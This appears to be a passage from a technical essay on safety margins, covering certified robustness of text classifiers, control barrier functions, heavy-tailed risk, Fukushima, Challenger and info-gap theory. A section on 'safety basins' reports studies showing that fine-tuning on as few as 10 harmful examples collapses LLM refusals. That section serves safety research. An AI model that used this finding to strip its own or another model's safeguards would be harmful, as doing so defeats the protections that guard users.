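*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) certifies text classifiers by a version of smoothing that deletes tokens at random instead of adding noise. It classifies many shortened copies of a text and takes the most common label. This works because two texts that differ by a few words often become identical once those words are gone.

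Suppose each token has a 90% chance of deletion, and a spam filter labels 80% of the shortened copies "spam". If someone inserts a token, the deletions remove it from 90% of the copies, which then look like copies of the original. The share labeled "spam" is therefore at least 0.9 × 80% = 72%. After four insertions it is at least 0.9⁴ × 80%, or 52%, so "spam" remains the majority label. After five, the lower bound falls to 47%, so a majority is no longer guaranteed.

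A substitution also removes a word from the original. In the worst case, every copy that kept that word was classified as spam, and all those "spam" answers are lost. With k substitutions, the share of "spam" answers can fall by as much as 1 − 0.9ᵏ. At least 53% remain after three substitutions, but as few as 46% may remain after four, so the certificate covers three.

Longer texts stay recognizable with a larger share of their words deleted, so Huang and colleagues delete more from them. Across four data sets, this increased the average certified radius by more than 50% compared with earlier methods. They also report that the median number of texts each certificate covers rose by up to 30 orders of magnitude. For a 100-token text and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 30 orders of magnitude correspond to only about five more edits, because each further edit multiplies the number of variants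 by about a million or more. Such a text has about 5 million variants with one substitution and 12 trillion with two.

A Lipschitz constant can also be defined in terms of edits. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) does this for convolutional classifiers that sort news articles by topic. The method can produce a certificate from a single run of the network, but verified accuracy was only 38.80% for one edit and 13.93% for two.

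Many certificates for text cover only word substitutions, not insertions or deletions. Some also rely on unproven assumptions. *CluCERT* (2025), which covers word substitutions in the input to language models, simplifies its formula by assuming that two events are approximately independent. If that assumption is wrong, the stated radius may be too large.

Edit distance is also a poor measure of meaning. "The film was good" and "the film was not good" are one insertion apart. If a classifier that separates praise from criticism has a certified radius of one edit at the first sentence, it must give both sentences the same label and so get one of them wrong. A complete paraphrase may keep the meaning but lie far outside the radius. Huang and colleagues accept that edit distance is only a proxy for similarity of meaning.

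### Safety basins

A model's weights can change as well as its input. Developers often train a language model further on new examples (fine-tuning), and this can undo earlier training to refuse harmful requests. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured how far the weights can move before refusals fail.

Peng and colleagues took four open models with seven or eight billion weights and changed the weights in random directions, scaling the change in each layer to the size of that layer's weights. At each step, they gave the model 80 harmful requests and measured the attack success rate, which is the share of replies that contained no typical phrase of refusal. The rate stayed close to its original level for small changes, then rose abruptly. They call the region of small changes a safety basin.

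The basin has a sharp edge, like the top of the dike. Part of the sharpness may come from scoring each reply only as safe or unsafe. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) find similar basins for mathematics and coding when they score finished answers, but a smooth surface when they measure the probabilities a model gives to its words. They argue that scoring is not the whole explanation, because inside a basin the wording of the replies often changes while the answers remain correct.

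A wide basin did not protect the models from fine-tuning. After training on just 10 harmful examples, LLaMA2's attack success rate rose from almost zero to 90.0%, and after 100 examples it was 100%. Mixing 100 safe examples with the 100 harmful ones kept it below 1%. Peng and colleagues also propose a score, VISAGE, that averages how far the attack success rate stays below 100% under random changes. LLaMA2 scored higher than another model, Vicuna, and had a lower attack success rate after fine-tuning. But this is weak evidence for the score, because it compares only two models, and Vicuna's rate after 10 examples was 95.0%, only slightly higher than LLaMA2's.

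Random changes reveal little about fine-tuning because they hardly move the weights in the direction that fine-tuning takes. In n dimensions, a random change typically moves only 1/√n of its length along any fixed direction, which is about 1/84,000 for seven billion weights. A random change would therefore have to be about 84,000 times as long as a fine-tuning step to move the weights equally far in that step's direction.

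Chen and colleagues tested this difference. For the model Qwen2.5-7B, they established with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions leave safety unchanged when the noise in each weight has a standard deviation of 0.01. They then used an optimizer to search for the most harmful direction, and even the smallest step they tested in that direction destroyed the model's abilities. Fine-tuning fell between these extremes. Further training on data similar to the original kept the model safe over about the same distance as random changes did. Ordinary instruction data kept it safe over a shorter distance, and harmful data made refusals collapse quickly.

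Chen and colleagues also apply randomized smoothing to the weights, which gives a guarantee for every direction. With noise of σ = 0.003 in each weight, the average safety score of the noisy model is at least 0.9 out of 1. The formula σ·Φ⁻¹(0.9) then gives a radius of about 0.004, within which the average score must stay above one half. The noise has a typical length of 0.003 × 84,000, or about 250. The model therefore tolerates random changes more than 60,000 times as long as those the guarantee covers.

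Both teams found wider basins in larger models. Chen and colleagues also widened a small model's basin by adding noise to its weights during training, and that model lost less of its earlier ability when they fine-tuned it.

Later training can shrink a basin even if the data are harmless. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 3,000 harmless examples. With randomly chosen examples, the model's VISAGE score fell from 78.5 to 57.0 and its attack success rate rose from 2.1% to 12.7%. With the examples that had the largest gradients, the score fell to 48.8 and the attack success rate rose to 18.4%. With moderate-gradient examples, the score fell only to 65.5 and the attack success rate rose to 5.8%. A developer who measures a basin once and then fine-tunes the model repeatedly may therefore have a much smaller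 margin than the original measurement suggests.

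## What does a margin buy when disturbances have no upper limit?

Wind gusts, measurement noise and customer demand have no obvious maximum. If a disturbance can be arbitrarily large, no finite margin rules out a violation, but a larger margin makes one less likely. How much less likely depends on how fast the probability of a disturbance falls as its size increases. Engineers often can't estimate this well, because large disturbances seldom occur.

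### Light and heavy tails

Suppose a disturbance follows a Gaussian (normal) distribution with mean zero and does harm in only one direction. A margin of three standard deviations fails with probability 0.00135, or about once in 740 trials. A margin of six standard deviations fails about once in a billion trials, which makes failure more than a million times less likely. The difference is this large because the Gaussian density at z standard deviations is proportional to e^(−z²/2), so doubling the margin quadruples the exponent.

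The Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom has a similar bell shape but a much heavier tail. Far from the centre, the chance of exceeding a margin t falls in proportion to 1/t³. Doubling the margin from 3 to 6 scale units cuts the chance of failure from 2.9% to 0.46%, about sixfold, and each later doubling cuts it about eightfold.

The comparison is slightly unfair because the standard deviation of this distribution is √3, or about 1.73 scale units. But even a margin of six standard deviations fails about once in 1,050 trials. An engineer who measured the standard deviation correctly but assumed a Gaussian distribution would underestimate the risk by a factor of about a million.

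Heavy tails can come from changing conditions. If noise is Gaussian on every trial but its standard deviation varies between trials, large disturbances are more common than under a single Gaussian with the same overall standard deviation. One such mixture produces the Student t distribution. Even a single doubling of the standard deviation reduces a margin of six standard deviations to three and makes failure more than a million times more likely.

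### Repeated exposure

If each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in n trials is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose disturbances are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, and only those in one direction can break the limit. With a margin of three standard deviations, the chance that at least one disturbance exceeds the margin in 1,000 trials is about 74%. With six, it is about one in a million. If each trial has the same nonzero chance of exceeding the margin, the chance of at least one failure approaches 1 as the number of trials grows.

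The next table shows the margin that keeps the chance of any failure at 1%.

| Number of trials | Gaussian, in standard deviations | Student t, in scale units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.33 | 4.54 |
| 1,000 | 4.26 | 48 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.61 | 479 |

If the noise is Gaussian, a plan needs little extra margin to keep the same overall chance of exceeding its limits over many more trials, but under the heavy tail, a thousand times as many trials eventually require ten times the margin.

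If the trials are not independent, the chance of at least one failure is still at most np, the sum of the separate chances. For six standard deviations and 1,000 trials, this again gives about one in a million. For three it gives 1.35, which sets no limit because a probability cannot exceed 1. The actual chance depends on how the trials are related. If the same disturbance persisted through all 1,000 trials, they would all fail or all succeed together, and the chance of failure at three standard deviations would be only 0.135%.

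A margin that grows over time can keep the chance of ever failing small, which a fixed margin cannot do. Suppose the kth trial has a failure chance of 0.01/(k(k + 1)). These chances add up to 0.01 over infinitely many trials, so the chance of ever failing is at most 1%. Under Gaussian noise, the margin would have to grow from 2.58 standard deviations on the first trial to 7.65 on the millionth. Under the Student t distribution, it would have to reach about 48,000 scale units by the millionth trial.

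### Chance constraints

A chance constraint requires g(x) ≥ 0 to hold with probability at least 1 − ε, instead of always. Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, trace the idea to work by Charnes and Cooper in the 1950s.

In the running example, suppose that the material needed per unit of each product is normally distributed, with means 3 and 4 and standard deviations 0.3 and 0.4, and that the two errors are independent. The plan (1, 1) then uses 7 units on average, with a standard deviation of √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. Its margin of 3 is six standard deviations, so it runs out of material about once in a billion times. For a general plan, the chance constraint becomes

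10 − 3x₁ − 4x₂ ≥ Ω√(0.09x₁² + 0.16x₂²),

where Ω is the required number of standard deviations. The right-hand side is the ellipsoidal back-off from robust optimization. The safety parameter of 5.24 that Ben-Tal and Nemirovski give for a one-in-a-million risk comes from the bound e^(−Ω²/2) for normal errors, as does their value of 9.6 for one in 10²⁰. The bound is cautious. The exact normal probability at 5.24 is about 8 in 100 million, and an Ω of 4.76 would be enough for one in a million.

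Ben-Tal and Nemirovski warn that this method is suitable only when there are strong reasons to believe that the errors are random and have a known "light tail" distribution. Cantelli's inequality shows how much depends on that knowledge. For any distribution with a finite variance, the chance of falling at least k standard deviations below the mean is at most

1/(1 + k²).

The mean and variance alone cannot give a smaller bound, because for each k some distribution attains this one. At k = 5.24 the bound is 3.5% instead of one in a million. A guarantee of one in a million would require k = 1,000. For the factory's plan (1, 1), the guarantee weakens from one in a billion to one in 37.

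If some shortage is tolerable, the planner can limit its size as well as its probability. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski describe a "globalized" version of robust optimization for this purpose. The plan must meet the constraint whenever the data are in their normal range. Outside that range, the violation may be at most α times the data's distance from it, for an α the planner chooses. In the factory, if the two material requirements leave their normal range by a straight-line distance s, the shortage is at most s√(x₁² + x₂²). So α can be as low as 1.41 for the plan (1, 1), but must be at least 3.33 for the most profitable plan, (10/3, 0). The planner can set this limit without knowing any probabilities, and it holds however large s is.

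### The reliability index

For a beam, the margin is its strength minus the load on it. If strength and load are independent and normal, the margin is also normal, and the reliability index β is the margin's mean divided by its standard deviation. The probability of failure is then Φ(−β), where Φ(a) is again the probability that a standard normal variable is below a. For the factory's plan (1, 1), β is 6.

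In 1974 Michael Hasofer and Niels Lind gave the index a geometric meaning. They divided each uncertain quantity's deviation from its mean by its standard deviation, which makes β the straight-line distance from the mean values to the nearest point of failure. At that point in the factory example, the first requirement is 3.6 standard deviations above its mean and the second is 4.8 above. The requirements are then 4.08 and 5.92, which use exactly 10 units, and the distance is √(3.6² + 4.8²) = 6. This is the normalized margin of a linear constraint, measured in standard deviations. For a curved limit, the standard first-order method replaces the limit with its tangent at the nearest point, so Φ(−β) only approximates the probability of failure.

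Structural codes set a target for β. The usual European target for an ordinary building with a working life of 50 years is 3.8, a failure probability of about 7 in 100,000. Spread over 50 independent years, that is about 1.4 in a million per year, which corresponds to an index of about 4.7. The two indices describe the same level of safety, so a target has to be stated with its period. The conversion assumes the years are independent, which is doubtful for strength, because a beam that is weak this year will probably be weak next year too.

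*Target Reliability*, from the Joint Committee on Structural Safety, bases its tentative target values for a one-year period on cost-benefit analysis. They depend on how expensive extra safety is and how serious a failure would be.

The reliability index can vary widely among designs that meet a code. JRC, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, calculated it for structural members that follow the European codes with different countries' choices of parameters. For a typical ratio of loads, the index ranged from 2.9 for a composite floor slab in Latvia to 6.8 for a masonry wall in the United Kingdom. Under a normal distribution, these correspond to failure probabilities of about 1 in 500 and 1 in 200 billion. The second probability is too small to check by counting failures, so its accuracy depends on the assumed tail of the distribution. JRC adds that a whole structure is normally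 more reliable than a single member.

### Replacing the distribution with samples

The scenario approach does not require the planner to assume a distribution. The planner collects N independent samples of the uncertain data and finds the best plan that meets the constraints for all of them. The guarantee concerns the next, unseen sample.

In the simplest case, with one variable, a town builds the lowest dike that would have held back N recorded floods. More than a fraction ε of future floods will overtop it only if every recorded flood came from the lower part of the distribution, which has a probability of less than 1 − ε. The chance of this is at most (1 − ε)ᴺ. With ε = 1%, the town needs 1,146 recorded floods to keep this chance below one in 100,000. At one flood per year, the record has to cover 1,146 years in which the climate didn't change.

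With more variables, more samples can influence the plan. In a convex problem with d variables, removing a sample changes the best plan for at most d of the samples. Campi and Garatti prove that the chance of ending up with a plan that violates the constraints more than a fraction ε of the time is at most

the sum, for i = 0 to d − 1, of C(N, i)εⁱ(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples out of N. For d = 1, this is the dike formula. They also show that no better general bound exists, because for some problems it is the exact probability.

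In one of their examples, 1,650 points come from an unknown distribution in the plane, and the task is to find the strip with the smallest vertical width that contains them all. The strip is described by its width, slope and height, so d = 3. With ε = 1%, the formula gives a probability of about one in 100,000 that the strip misses more than 1% of the distribution. An earlier bound gave 48.4, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

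This result holds for heavy tails too, but very small risks require a lot of data. For ten variables and the same confidence, Campi and Garatti calculate that 2,942 samples are enough to limit the violation rate to 1%, and 29,513 for 0.1%. For a rate of one in a million, the formula gives about 30 million. The guarantee limits how often violations occur but not how large they are, and it assumes that future data come from the same distribution as the samples.

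### How long until the limit is crossed?

When deviations persist from one moment to the next, the trials are not independent, and a more natural question is how long the system will stay within its limit. *First exit times of solutions of non-linear stochastic differential equations* (Imkeller and Pavlyukevich, 2004) studies a system with state x. Without noise, x moves with velocity −U′(x), where U is a valley-shaped function with its lowest point at zero, so x returns to zero. Random noise of strength ε disturbs this motion.

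If the noise is Gaussian, the system has to climb the side of the valley through many small pushes. For weak noise, the mean time until it crosses a limit at distance a grows roughly as

e^(2U(a)/ε²).

If the restoring force is proportional to the deviation, U(a) is proportional to a², so the exponent grows with the square of the margin. Take U(x) = x²/2, and let k be the margin in standard deviations of the system's ordinary fluctuations. The more precise formula that Imkeller and Pavlyukevich quote then gives a mean time of about

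(√(2π)/k)·e^(k²/2),

measured in relaxation times, the time in which an undisturbed deviation shrinks by a factor of e. For k = 3 the formula gives about 75, and for k = 6 about 27 million. If the relaxation time is one minute, doubling the margin extends the mean time from just over an hour to about 52 years. The gain is smaller if the restoring force levels off at large deviations, because U(a) then grows only in proportion to a, and so does the exponent.

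Imkeller and Pavlyukevich then add heavy-tailed jumps, with the rate of jumps larger than u proportional to u^(−α), for some α between 0 and 2. They prove that the mean time until the system crosses the limit is about

α(a/ε)^α.

Doubling the margin now multiplies the mean time by 2^α, which is always less than 4. Part of the motivation for this work was a climate record from Greenland ice, which shows that temperatures around the North Atlantic rose by 5 to 10 °C within a few decades at most. Earlier work had found noise with α of about 1.75 in that record, and at this value doubling the margin multiplies the mean time by about 3.4.

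The function U does not appear in this formula because the system crosses the limit in a single large jump instead of climbing to it. Doubling the restoring force therefore makes almost no difference under heavy-tailed jumps when the noise is weak, and only a larger distance to the limit or smaller jumps will help. Under Gaussian noise, doubling the force doubles the exponent, which can enormously extend the time before the system crosses the limit.

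*First exit times for Lévy-driven diffusions with exponentially light jumps* (Imkeller, Pavlyukevich and Wetzel, 2009) shows that the mean exit time doesn't follow the Gaussian formula even when large jumps are very rare. The result covers jumps that exceed u at a rate of e^(−u^α), for any positive α. When α is below 1, one big jump causes the exit, and the logarithm of the mean exit time grows as the margin to the power α. When α is above 1, several large jumps in quick succession cause the exit, and the logarithm grows only slightly faster than the margin. It never grows as the square of the margin, as it would with Gaussian disturbances, even when the jump sizes have a lighter tail than a Gaussian. An engineer therefore can't use the Gaussian formula for shocks that arrive as separate jumps, even if the sizes of those shocks have a light tail.

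All these formulas are approximations for weak noise. They also assume that the noise has the same distribution at all times and that each push is independent of earlier ones.

### What can a controller guarantee?

Feedback can keep a system within its limits forever if disturbances are bounded and the actuators are strong enough, but this is generally impossible when disturbances are unbounded. Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues (2023) note in *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* that a system with unbounded disturbances will leave any bounded safe set with probability 1 if it runs forever, because a large enough disturbance will eventually occur.

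*Bounding Stochastic Safety* (Cosner, Culbertson and Ames, 2024) gives a small example in which even the best control can't guarantee safety against unbounded disturbances. At each step, the controller can set the state to any value, then a Gaussian disturbance with standard deviation 1 is added, and the result has to stay between −1 and 1. The best choice is always zero, which still fails 32% of the time at each step. The chance of staying safe through ten steps is about 2%.

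When disturbances have no upper limit, a margin can guarantee safety only with some probability and over a finite number of steps. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (Mestres, Werner and colleagues, 2025) requires that from every safe state, the margin after the next step is at least a fixed fraction of the current margin, with probability at least 1 − δ. The chance of staying safe for H steps is then at least (1 − δ)ᴴ. For 99% safety over 1,000 steps, δ can be at most about one in 100,000. The paper assumes that the disturbances have the same distribution at every time and in every state. Since that distribution is often unknown, the paper derives conditions on the control that need only its mean and variance, using Cantelli's inequality, or only samples, using the scenario approach. With δ = 0.00001, the Cantelli condition requires the expected margin to exceed the required one by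 316 standard deviations, compared with 4.3 for a Gaussian.

Another approach follows the average margin over the whole run. Suppose that the margin h can never exceed B, and that the controller keeps its expected loss to at most c per step. After k of K steps, consider the quantity

B − h + c(K − k).

It is never negative and never rises on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that such a quantity ever exceeds B is at most its starting value divided by B. A violation, h < 0, would make it exceed B. So if the margin starts at h₀, the chance of a violation within K steps is at most

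1 − (h₀ − cK)/B.

This covers unbounded disturbances, but the bound falls only in proportion to the starting margin. Cosner and colleagues (2024) obtain much lower bounds from Freedman's inequality, which also uses limits on the margin's variance at each step and on how far the margin can fall below its expected value. For example, suppose B is 20, c is 0.01, and each step has a standard deviation of at most 0.2 and never takes the margin more than 1 below its expected value.

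| Starting margin | Steps | Bound from Ville's inequality | Bound from Freedman's inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 80% | 21% |
| 10 | 100 | 55% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 500 | 75% | 56% |

Freedman's bound allows the distribution of disturbances to change over time, provided that the limits hold throughout. If a single disturbance can reduce the margin by any amount, no such limit exists and the bound doesn't apply.

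In practice a controller also has to estimate the state. *Stochastic Control Barrier Functions under State Estimation* (2026) splits the risk into two parts. The estimated margin may fall below a chosen threshold, or it may stay above the threshold while the true margin is negative. A large initial margin reduces the first risk exponentially, while long horizons and uncertain predictions increase it. Raising the threshold reduces the second risk but increases the first.

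### A guarantee that failed

A guarantee of permanent safety briefly seemed possible in continuous time. *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2020) considers systems under Brownian motion, the continuous version of Gaussian noise. According to its third theorem, a system that starts safe stays safe forever with probability 1 if the controller always keeps the average rate of change of the margin h at or above −h. Without noise, this is the ordinary barrier condition, and it does keep the system safe.

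In *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold*, Clark and Fan (2023) disprove the theorem with pure Brownian motion and the constraint x ≥ 0. The theorem's condition holds because the average rate of change of x is zero, which is above −x whenever x is positive. But Brownian motion that starts at 1 has a 32% chance of crossing zero by time 1 and a 92% chance by time 100. The condition restricts only the average motion, and the random motion is as strong at the boundary as anywhere else.

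The proof divides time at the moments when the margin crosses a chosen level, then establishes the result on each interval in turn. This fails because Brownian motion can cross a level infinitely often in an instant, so the intervals can all shrink to a single moment and leave the rest of time uncovered. At least five later papers had relied on the guarantee, according to So and colleagues.

They also prove that a stronger condition does work. It uses a reciprocal barrier function, such as 1/h, which grows without limit as the system approaches the boundary. To keep this function finite, the average push away from the boundary must also grow without limit, and fast enough. If the random motion of h has constant strength σ, a push of σ²/(2h) is enough to stop h from ever reaching zero. A push proportional to 1/√h grows too slowly, and So and colleagues show that it leaves a positive chance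 of failure.

For a robot near a wall, with σ = 0.1 metres per square root of a second, the sufficient push is 0.5 metres per second at a distance of 1 centimetre and 5 metres per second at 1 millimetre. No real actuator can keep increasing its push at this rate all the way to the wall. The proof also requires continuous motion, so it doesn't cover disturbances that arrive as jumps, which could carry the robot past the region where the push is strong.

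Researchers have therefore continued to study safety over finite horizons. *Verification and Control for Finite-Time Safety of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Functions* (2019) bounds the chance of leaving a safe region within a fixed time. Such methods search for a barrier certificate, a function whose existence proves that this chance is below a chosen threshold. If the search fails, the system may still be safe, because earlier conditions of this kind were sufficient but not necessary.

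Xue (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification*, closes this gap for a broad class of systems under Brownian noise. If the true chance of leaving the safe set is strictly below the threshold from every starting state, a polynomial certificate exists. When polynomials also describe the system and its limits, searching polynomials of increasing degree will eventually find a certificate, under standard algebraic assumptions. The theorem guarantees only that some finite degree will work, and searching high degrees can take a lot of computation. It also requires a bounded safe set with a smooth boundary, and noise that acts in every direction.

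One step of Xue's proof shows what distance from the boundary buys over a short time t. If the system starts at least ρ from the boundary, has n dimensions, and has noise of strength at most S, the chance that it leaves the safe set by time t is at most

2n·e^(−ρ²/(8nS²t)).

Doubling the distance quadruples the exponent, as in the Gaussian case. The same bound therefore holds for four times as long, provided that the longer period is still short enough for the formula to apply.

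## What if the assumed bound on disturbances is wrong?

Almost every guarantee so far depends on an assumption the planner makes about disturbances, usually a largest size or a probability distribution. If that assumption is false, the theorem is still true, but it no longer applies to the plan. The factory's plan (1, 1), with 10 units of material and a true radius of 0.6, can go wrong in three ways.

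1. The disturbance exceeds the bound. The workers make 1.5 of each product, which is 0.71 away from the plan and needs 10.5 units of material.
2. The disturbance is of a kind that the model leaves out. The workers make exactly one of each product, but 4 units of the stock have spoiled. The plan needs 7 units and only 6 are left.
3. A constraint is missing. Each product also takes 2 hours on a machine that is free for only 3.5 hours. The plan needs 4 hours, so it was infeasible before anything disturbed it.

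A larger margin doesn't help equally in all three cases. If the factory buys 5 more units of material, it can absorb the extra output and the spoilage, but the machine is still half an hour short. The minimum margin doesn't reflect this shortage because it is the smallest margin among the constraints that someone wrote down.

### Fukushima Daiichi

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off Japan's Pacific coast sent a tsunami over the seawalls of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The plant lost its power and then its cooling, and three reactor cores melted. The IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* describes how the assumed maximum tsunami height changed over the plant's life.

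| Height | Origin |
|---|---|
| 3.1 m | Original design |
| 5.5 m | Height the seawalls were built for |
| 6.1 m | Operator's estimate in 2009 |
| About 15 m | Operator's trial calculation, 2007 to 2009 |
| 14 to 15 m | Largest wave on 11 March 2011, at its farthest point inland |

The designers took the 3.1 metres from observations at a nearby port of the tsunami that crossed the Pacific after Chile's 1960 earthquake. They had no records of tsunami heights at the site or of earthquakes in the sea just off it, and they treated this lack of data as support for the low figure. But a short record may not contain the largest earthquake a fault can produce, so common international practice was to assume an earthquake larger than any on record, at the point closest to the site. The earthquake assessment for the first two reactors did not do this.

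The operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), reassessed the hazard several times, although no regulation required it to. It used a method that the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published in 2002, which assumed that no earthquake along the stretch of the Japan Trench off the plant would cause a tsunami. Each reassessment by this method made the same assumption, so none could test it. In 2009, newer data on tides and the sea floor increased the estimate to 6.1 metres, and TEPCO raised the motors of some cooling pumps but did nothing to keep water away from the emergency generators.

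Without that assumption, the trial calculation gave a wave of about 15 metres for a magnitude 8.3 earthquake off the Fukushima coast, enough to flood the main buildings. TEPCO and the regulator, NISA, decided that the result needed further study, and the utilities asked the Society of Civil Engineers to review the earthquake models. That review was still under way when the tsunami came. TEPCO had taken no precautions against the higher figure, and NISA had not pressed it to. TEPCO (2011) also lists in its timeline a survey for sediment from the Jogan tsunami of 869, which found none in the south of Fukushima Prefecture. Like the missing records at the site, missing sediment is weak evidence for an upper limit.

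The tsunami's height was foreseeable even though Japanese scientists did not consider a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off Fukushima credible, because the trial calculation reached 15 metres with a much smaller earthquake. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) argues that the plant would have withstood the tsunami if its owner had upgraded the design in line with state-of-the-art safety approaches. This is hard to prove, but the Onagawa plant provides some support. Synolakis and Kanoğlu (2015), in *The Fukushima accident was preventable*, point out that a tsunami of about the same height hit Onagawa and left the plant "remarkably undamaged".

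The earthquake also proved a second assumption wrong, but with a very different result. The shaking at five of the six reactors was significantly stronger than the designers had estimated, yet the IAEA found no sign that it had caused notable damage to safety equipment, and credits the large margins in Japanese earthquake design. The evidence is incomplete because radiation made it hard for the Japanese government's investigators to inspect the reactors and their piping directly. A margin can therefore cover an error in the bound, provided the error is smaller than the margin that remains.

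The accident also involved the other two errors. The reactors had batteries that let them survive for eight hours without AC power. That allowance assumed that whatever cut off the power would not damage the batteries, but the flood disabled them or their connections at three reactors within about 15 minutes. Nobody had enforced the constraint that the switchgear stay dry. Two air-cooled generators apparently survived the flood undamaged, but the equipment that connected them to the plant was in a basement.

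### A safety factor of three

A safety factor is a margin expressed as a ratio. A beam that can carry three times its expected load has a safety factor of three. In January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch because hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. On earlier flights, gas had eroded some of the rings, in one case to a third of the ring's radius. In a test, a ring did not fail until engineers had cut it to a depth of one full radius, so officials argued that there was "a safety factor of three".

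In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman called this a strange use of the term. He compared the rings to a new bridge on which a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load. The bridge is still standing, but its design has failed and it has no safety factor.

The two sides measured the margin against different constraints. Let e be the depth of erosion as a fraction of the radius. The design allowed no erosion, so its constraint was −e ≥ 0, and erosion of e = 1/3 violated it with a margin of −1/3. The officials replaced this constraint with 1 − e ≥ 0, which gave the same erosion a margin of 2/3.

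Feynman's objection to the change has force because nobody understood what controlled the erosion, which varied from flight to flight and from joint to joint. The change could be defended on the grounds that the crew's safety depended on whether the seal held, and a slightly eroded ring may hold. But the formula for predicting erosion was a curve fitted to data that lay up to a factor of two above and below it, so the next erosion could easily be twice the prediction, which would take e from 1/3 to 2/3. If the unpredictable strength of the gas stream doubled it again, e would be 4/3 and the ring would fail. Gas had also blown past rings that had eroded only partly or not at all, so depth of erosion was the wrong quantity to limit.

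Officials also cited the success of earlier flights. The shuttle had flown 24 times before Challenger's last launch, but even if each flight had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, 24 successes in a row would happen more than a third of the time.

Feynman found the same loosening in the rules for the main engines. The original rule was to run two sample engines for twice the time they were meant to certify. For the blades of one turbine, the limit later became 1,375 seconds at full power, the time at which inspectors had first found cracks. They had last seen uncracked blades at 1,100 seconds, so half the shortest time to a crack would have been between 550 and 688 seconds. Officials replied that 1,375 was cautious because one turbine had run for 3,800 seconds without cracks, and half of that was 1,900. But two other samples that ran at least as long had 17 cracked blades between them. The programme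 eventually counted only a broken blade as a failure, and by that definition no engine had failed.

Feynman accepted that regular inspections might catch every crack before a blade broke. The US aviation regulator was considering a rule that would count the time a crack takes to grow as part of the margin, but only for well-tested materials, with known models and within the range of past experience. The shuttle's engines met none of these conditions.

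### The dispute over info-gap decision theory

In both accidents, people trusted an estimate too much. Yakov Ben-Haim's info-gap decision theory is a method for making decisions when the estimate may be badly wrong and nobody can give a bound on the error or a probability distribution. The planner starts from the best available estimate and sets a requirement that the outcome must meet. For each option, the planner finds the largest h such that the requirement holds whenever reality is within h of the estimate. This h is the option's robustness, and the planner prefers the most robust option.

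Suppose that one investment has an estimated return of 10 and loses 2 for every unit of error, while another has an estimated return of 8 and loses 1. If the investor requires a return of at least q, the first investment's robustness is (10 − q)/2 and the second's is 8 − q. These are normalized margins. The first investment is more robust if q is above 6, and the second if q is below 6. Each has zero robustness when q equals its own estimated return. An investor who needs only 4 should therefore take the second, although its estimated return is lower.

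Ben-Haim's case is strongest when the planner has no uncertainty set, which robust optimization requires. His method needs no outer limit on the error, and it identifies options that look best only if the estimate is exactly right. In some problems, ranking options by robustness also ranks them correctly by probability of success, whatever the probability distribution. For example, if two options fail only when the same quantity is too low, the more robust one succeeds whenever the other does, so it is at least as likely to succeed.

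Moshe Sniedovich has called info-gap a "voodoo decision theory". He objects that a method for severe uncertainty should not examine only the values near an estimate, because severe uncertainty makes the estimate untrustworthy. The distance to the nearest failure gives no information about what happens farther away.

A farmer's choice between two crops illustrates the objection. The farmer estimates that 200 millimetres of rain will fall during the season, but anything from 0 to 1,000 is possible. Crop A succeeds with 150 to 250 millimetres, and crop B with 180 or more. Crop A can tolerate an error of 50 millimetres in either direction from the estimate and crop B only 20, so crop A ranks higher under info-gap. Yet crop A fails across 90% of the possible range, and crop B across only 18%.

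Sniedovich also argues that the theory is not new. Its robustness is a stability radius, a measure that dates from the 1960s and is meant for small changes around a trusted value. It is also a case of Abraham Wald's maximin rule, which chooses the option whose worst outcome is best. Suppose the planner chooses h along with the option, and receives a payoff of h if the requirement holds for every error within h and a huge penalty otherwise. The best worst-case payoff is then the info-gap robustness.

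Ben-Haim replies that his method is not a worst-case analysis, because it sets no limit on how wrong the estimate can be. If errors are unlimited, the worst outcome may be unlimited too, which would make comparing worst cases useless. The farmer has this problem even with a limited range, because both crops fail somewhere in it. Ben-Haim's defenders add that the estimate is still the best available, so it is useful to know how wrong it can be before a plan fails.

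The second reply does not justify the ranking. Hayes and colleagues (2013), in *Severe uncertainty and info-gap decision theory*, criticize the method for its sensitivity to the initial estimate, its focus on values near that estimate, and the arbitrary way users scale the errors. They add that defending the method by calling values near the estimate more plausible contradicts its premise that nobody knows how plausible the values are.

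The ranking can be sensitive to the estimate. If the farmer's estimate is 215 millimetres instead of 200, both crops have a robustness of 35, and above 215 crop B is preferable. Scaling can also reverse a ranking. Suppose one plan fails if rainfall is 40 millimetres below the estimate, and another if the temperature is 2 degrees above it. The first plan is twice as robust as the second if a degree counts as much as 10 millimetres, but less robust if a degree counts as much as 30.

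Sniedovich's alternative of looking at the whole range also has a hidden assumption, because counting crop B as successful over 82% of the range treats every millimetre as equally important, much as a uniform probability distribution would. Which crop is more likely to succeed depends on how good the estimate is. If errors are normally distributed around 200 millimetres, crop A is more likely to succeed when their standard deviation is below about 54 millimetres, and crop B when it is above. A farmer who cannot say even roughly whether the standard deviation is above or below 54 millimetres has no good reason to follow the info-gap ranking.

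### Safety factors or probabilities?

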